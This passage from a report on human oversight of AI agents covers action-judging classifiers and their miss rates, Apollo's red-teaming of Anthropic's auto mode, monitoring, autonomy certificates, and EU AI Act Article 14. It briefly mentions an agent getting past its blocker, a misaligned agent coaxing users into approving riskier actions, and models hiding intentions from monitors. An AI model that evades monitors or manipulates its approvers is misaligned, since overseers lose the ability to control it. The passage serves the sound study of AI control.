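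Baum and colleagues' account is philosophical, and they don't test it. Written policies did poorly in Yan's experiment, which is discouraging, but Yan simulated only one day and so hardly tested the repeated revision that Baum and colleagues rely on most. Reading records also takes sustained attention, and Baum and colleagues leave open how long people can keep it up. They warn that agendas and logs could become "oversight theatre", and they doubt that current systems meet their conditions. They think nobody should deploy a high-risk agent that needs this kind of oversight but can't yet have it.

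### A classifier that judges each action

Anthropic's auto mode replaces the human approver with a classifier model. Many actions don't require its review, including reading and searching files and editing files inside the user's project, where version control keeps the earlier copies. The classifier reviews most other actions, including commands and web requests, before Claude Code takes them.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't use it to justify a bad action. It removes the results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks information it needs. If the agent tries to cancel a job called "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up.

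More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, switching off logs, using passwords the agent came across, and skipping a review. The classifier is supposed to treat anything the user didn't ask for as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete the copies on a shared server. When one agent delegates work to another, the classifier checks the handover, because the second agent receives the first one's instructions as though they came from the user.

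Anthropic's ban on sending code or secrets outside applies even when the user asks the agent to send them. A user who still wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command herself. After any block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to work around the block. After too many blocks, the user takes over approvals, or the program ends if the agent is running without a user.

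The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flagged, this time reasoning in writing. When Anthropic described the design, it published these error rates:

| Test set | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
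| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 20, to one call in 250, but it also lets through dangerous actions that the filter had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, when a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the shared history.

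The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The rate also depends on the kind of danger, and was 5.7% for artificial attempts.

In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research tried to fool the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the attacks that worked, and Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

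The improvement on unfamiliar attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was given. But Apollo tested the old and new classifiers on the same hidden attacks, so those attacks couldn't target weaknesses in the new one. The Road Runner agent, by contrast, got past its Blocker by finding a weakness in it. Anthropic also says that the 7% applies to attacks built to fool the classifier and doesn't predict its miss rate in ordinary work.

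### Whether the judge shares the agent's blind spots

At launch the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the agent could run on that model too. A classifier that uses the same model as the agent may repeat the agent's mistakes. The misses over consent are consistent with this, because the agent and the classifier both read more permission into a request than the user had given. But the requests may simply have been ambiguous. People also struggled with the commands that fooled the classifier in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

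The 17% miss rate already includes some of this effect, because Claude had attempted all 52 actions. But an action entered the set only if an employee refused it or someone flagged it later, so the rate can't include mistakes that both the staff and the models missed.

Anthropic could measure the effect with two classifiers, adjusted to raise the same number of false alarms, one built on Claude and the other on another company's model. Both would judge dangerous actions by agents from both companies. If each classifier missed more of the actions by agents from the same company as its underlying model, shared blind spots would be the likely explanation.

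Until someone runs such a test, withholding the agent's reasoning from the classifier is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't make the two models independent. Auto mode also requires the user to word her requests clearly, because the classifier treats them as evidence of consent.

### Agents that stop and ask

An agent can also decide when to involve a person. Claude Code asks more questions on complex tasks, where people are less involved and its questions therefore matter most. The Decoder gives writing a compiler and finding unknown security flaws as examples of such tasks.

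When it asks depends largely on what its training rewarded. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 for a failed one, and subtracts $c$ for each question. If the agent succeeds with probability $p_{\text{guess}}$ when it guesses and $p_{\text{ask}}$ when it asks first, asking earns more reward if

$$p_{\text{ask}} - p_{\text{guess}} > c$$

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for success, and its chance of success is 0.95 if it asks a question and 0.70 if it guesses. It should learn to ask if the penalty for asking is 0.1 and to guess if the penalty is 0.3. If nobody answers questions during training, asking doesn't raise the chance of success, so any penalty, however small, trains the agent not to ask.

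This calculation is much like Horvitz's, except that the developer sets the penalties and the user can't see them. It also leaves out how bad a failure is. If a clumsy booking and a deleted mailbox both earn a reward of 0, training gives the agent no more reason to ask before deleting a mailbox than before making a booking. A developer could correct this by penalising harmful failures more heavily, but would have to anticipate which failures are harmful.

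Feng and colleagues consider it an open problem how an agent can reliably recognise which actions are important enough to need approval. They also worry that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

Even a well-trained agent asks only when it registers doubt. If the mail assistant misreads the calendar and treats Friday as free, it has no reason to ask about Friday. The same weights produce both the action and the decision to ask, so one error can cause a bad action and suppress the question that would have caught it. The agent's questions are a useful addition to other safeguards, but they can't replace an outside check.

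### Monitoring with a person on the loop

A monitor lets the agent act and alerts a person when something looks wrong. It can examine the model's actions, its written reasoning, or both. Anthropic points out that the two complement each other, because a model may hide bad intentions in its reasoning but still take an action that breaks a rule, or reveal them in its reasoning while its actions look harmless.

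Serious problems are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose agents do 10,000 jobs a day and ten go seriously wrong. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the other jobs produces about 109 alerts, of which nine are real. At five minutes each, the alerts take about nine hours to read. The firm can make the monitor less sensitive and miss more problems, or keep all the alerts and risk the same fatigue that makes people click through permission prompts. A false alarm from auto mode's classifier takes up less of people's time, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed without involving anyone.

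The person monitoring the agent also needs the authority and means to intervene. The stop control should work outside the agent, where the agent can't disable it. It helps if she can slow the agent down or cut off a single tool, because people hesitate to shut down a whole system over an alert that is probably false. Monitoring suits harm that builds up slowly, because an alert comes too late if the first wrong action does all the damage.

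### Autonomy granted by degrees

A firm doesn't have to choose one safeguard for everything an agent does. It can decide where a person intervenes according to how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* names four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that users set themselves. For the mail assistant, the result might look like this:

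| Action | If it is wrong | The owner's part |
|---|---|---|
| File a message | She moves it back | She looks at a sample each week |
| Offer a free appointment | She has to apologise and rebook | She can cancel the reply for ten minutes |
| Promise a refund | The firm will probably have to pay | She approves each one |
| Delete customer records | The records are gone | She withholds the permission |

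She then sees far fewer prompts, and the remaining ones are about decisions she can judge. The arrangement fails if an action that looks harmless has important consequences. For example, offering Friday at ten matters more than the table shows if the customer is a concert hall with a performance that evening.

As the assistant builds up a good record, she can loosen the controls. But the record has to be long to prove much, as with the driverless cars. If errors are independent, she needs about 300 actions without a mistake to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. The assistant might file 300 messages in two days, but mistakes with refunds matter more, and at six refunds a week it would take almost a year to reach 300. A new model may also make different mistakes, so the old record is a weak guide after an upgrade.

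Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body should certify how autonomous an agent may be. An "autonomy certificate" would state the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate with a given model, tools and surroundings. To get one, a developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent doesn't exceed that level. The certifier would run private tests before issuing the certificate. A developer who later changed the model or added a tool would have to renew the certificate, though a minor change might need only a quick review.

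An autonomy certificate could tell other developers whether an agent waits for orders or acts alone. If every agent in a team waits for orders, nothing happens, and if they all act alone, people will find the team hard to steer. But the certificate wouldn't show that an agent is safe. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that can earn money only after a user clicks "approve" may be nearly as risky as one that earns it without approval.

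A single autonomy level also doesn't fit some products well. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* page rates the product from L1 to L4, depending on how the user runs it. A certificate for the highest level wouldn't show how most people use the product. If the certificate were for a lower level, it would be wrong as soon as someone changed the settings, so the developer would have to lock them, which customers may resist.

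Certifiers would also need an affordable test. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code around the model for its possible impact and the oversight it allows, without running the agent. This inexpensive method can show whether a permission check exists, but not how often a model will request help on its own, since that depends on training. Feng and colleagues therefore regard code inspection as only a preliminary step.

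### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The requirement would not normally cover the piano tuners' assistant, but it might if the firm also used the assistant to rank job applicants.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to competent people.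 Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. The closest requirement it contains is for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The EU has postponed these duties through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

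The requirements fit agents less well than they fit systems that produce an output for someone to act on. A recruiter can disregard a low score for an applicant, but she can't reverse a rejection email that the applicant has read. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the data in a worse state than letting it finish.

Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight can satisfy Article 14. Readable records would support monitoring, an agenda written as reasons would help people interpret what the agent did, and revisions together with outside controls would let them override it. The argument is convincing for monitoring but weaker for overriding. A revised agenda changes only what the agent does next, so overriding would depend almost entirely on the outside controls. Their comparison also omits the requirement on automation bias, where human oversight has the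 poorest record.

The Act treats an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, with a provider's duties. It is not yet settled whether writing a detailed agenda for an agent counts as such a modification. If it does, firms that supervise their agents most carefully could take on the most legal responsibility.

### Not building the most autonomous systems

Some researchers would rather not build agents that need so much containment. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and that agents with partial autonomy can provide many of the same benefits. They recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that some 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People checked the warning against data from other systems and found it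 was wrong.

It is difficult to decide which agents a ban should cover. The top level of the paper's scale is systems that write and run new code by themselves, which coding agents already do, so a ban at that level would cover popular products. A ban only on agents that nobody can interrupt would be much narrower, but it would leave most of the risks in this report in place.

Feng and colleagues see a few reasons to build an agent at the observer level. If a task is too complex for the user to follow, their interventions may make the result worse. Full autonomy may also be acceptable in a closed environment, where the agent can't affect anything outside it. OpenAI mistakenly thought it had such an environment in July 2026, so developers would need strong evidence that theirs is closed.

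Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose an alternative they call Scientist AI. It would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. It could help scientists with research or serve as a guardrail for agents, by estimating how likely a proposed action is to do harm:

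$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $D$ is the data and $T$ runs over the theories. Suppose the mail assistant is about to pay a refund. Under one theory, which has a probability of 90%, the request is genuine and the chance of harm is 1%. Under the other, which has a probability of 10%, the request is fraudulent and the chance of harm is 80%. The probability of harm is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.8$, or about 9%. With a limit of 5%, the guardrail would block the refund. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate 1% and allow the refund.

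This guardrail would do the same job as auto mode's classifier, and someone would still have to choose the limit and tolerate false alarms. Because training wouldn't have rewarded it for finishing tasks, it should be less likely to allow a shortcut. It could still miss a danger that none of its theories included. The paper sets out a research plan and doesn't test a working system.

A common reply is that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal,

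$$a^* = \arg\max_a P(\text{goal} \mid a, D)$$

then write a short program that carries out the answer and asks again. Language models went through much the same change when developers put text predictors into loops with tools. Keeping Scientist AI non-agentic would therefore depend on who can use it and what they may connect to it, as well as on how its developers train it.

Customers also want agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise, because people are slow and because choosing actions also helps a system learn and compute more efficiently. A recent commercial example fits the first reason. Anthropic reports that the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has finished code changes to review in the morning, work its engineers would have to do themselves if the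 system only answered questions.

Demand for agents makes voluntary restraint expensive, though it doesn't show that agents are safe. A developer that sells only predictions will lose customers to competitors whose agents complete the work, unless a law restricts all developers or enough customers will pay for a predictor that checks other companies' agents.
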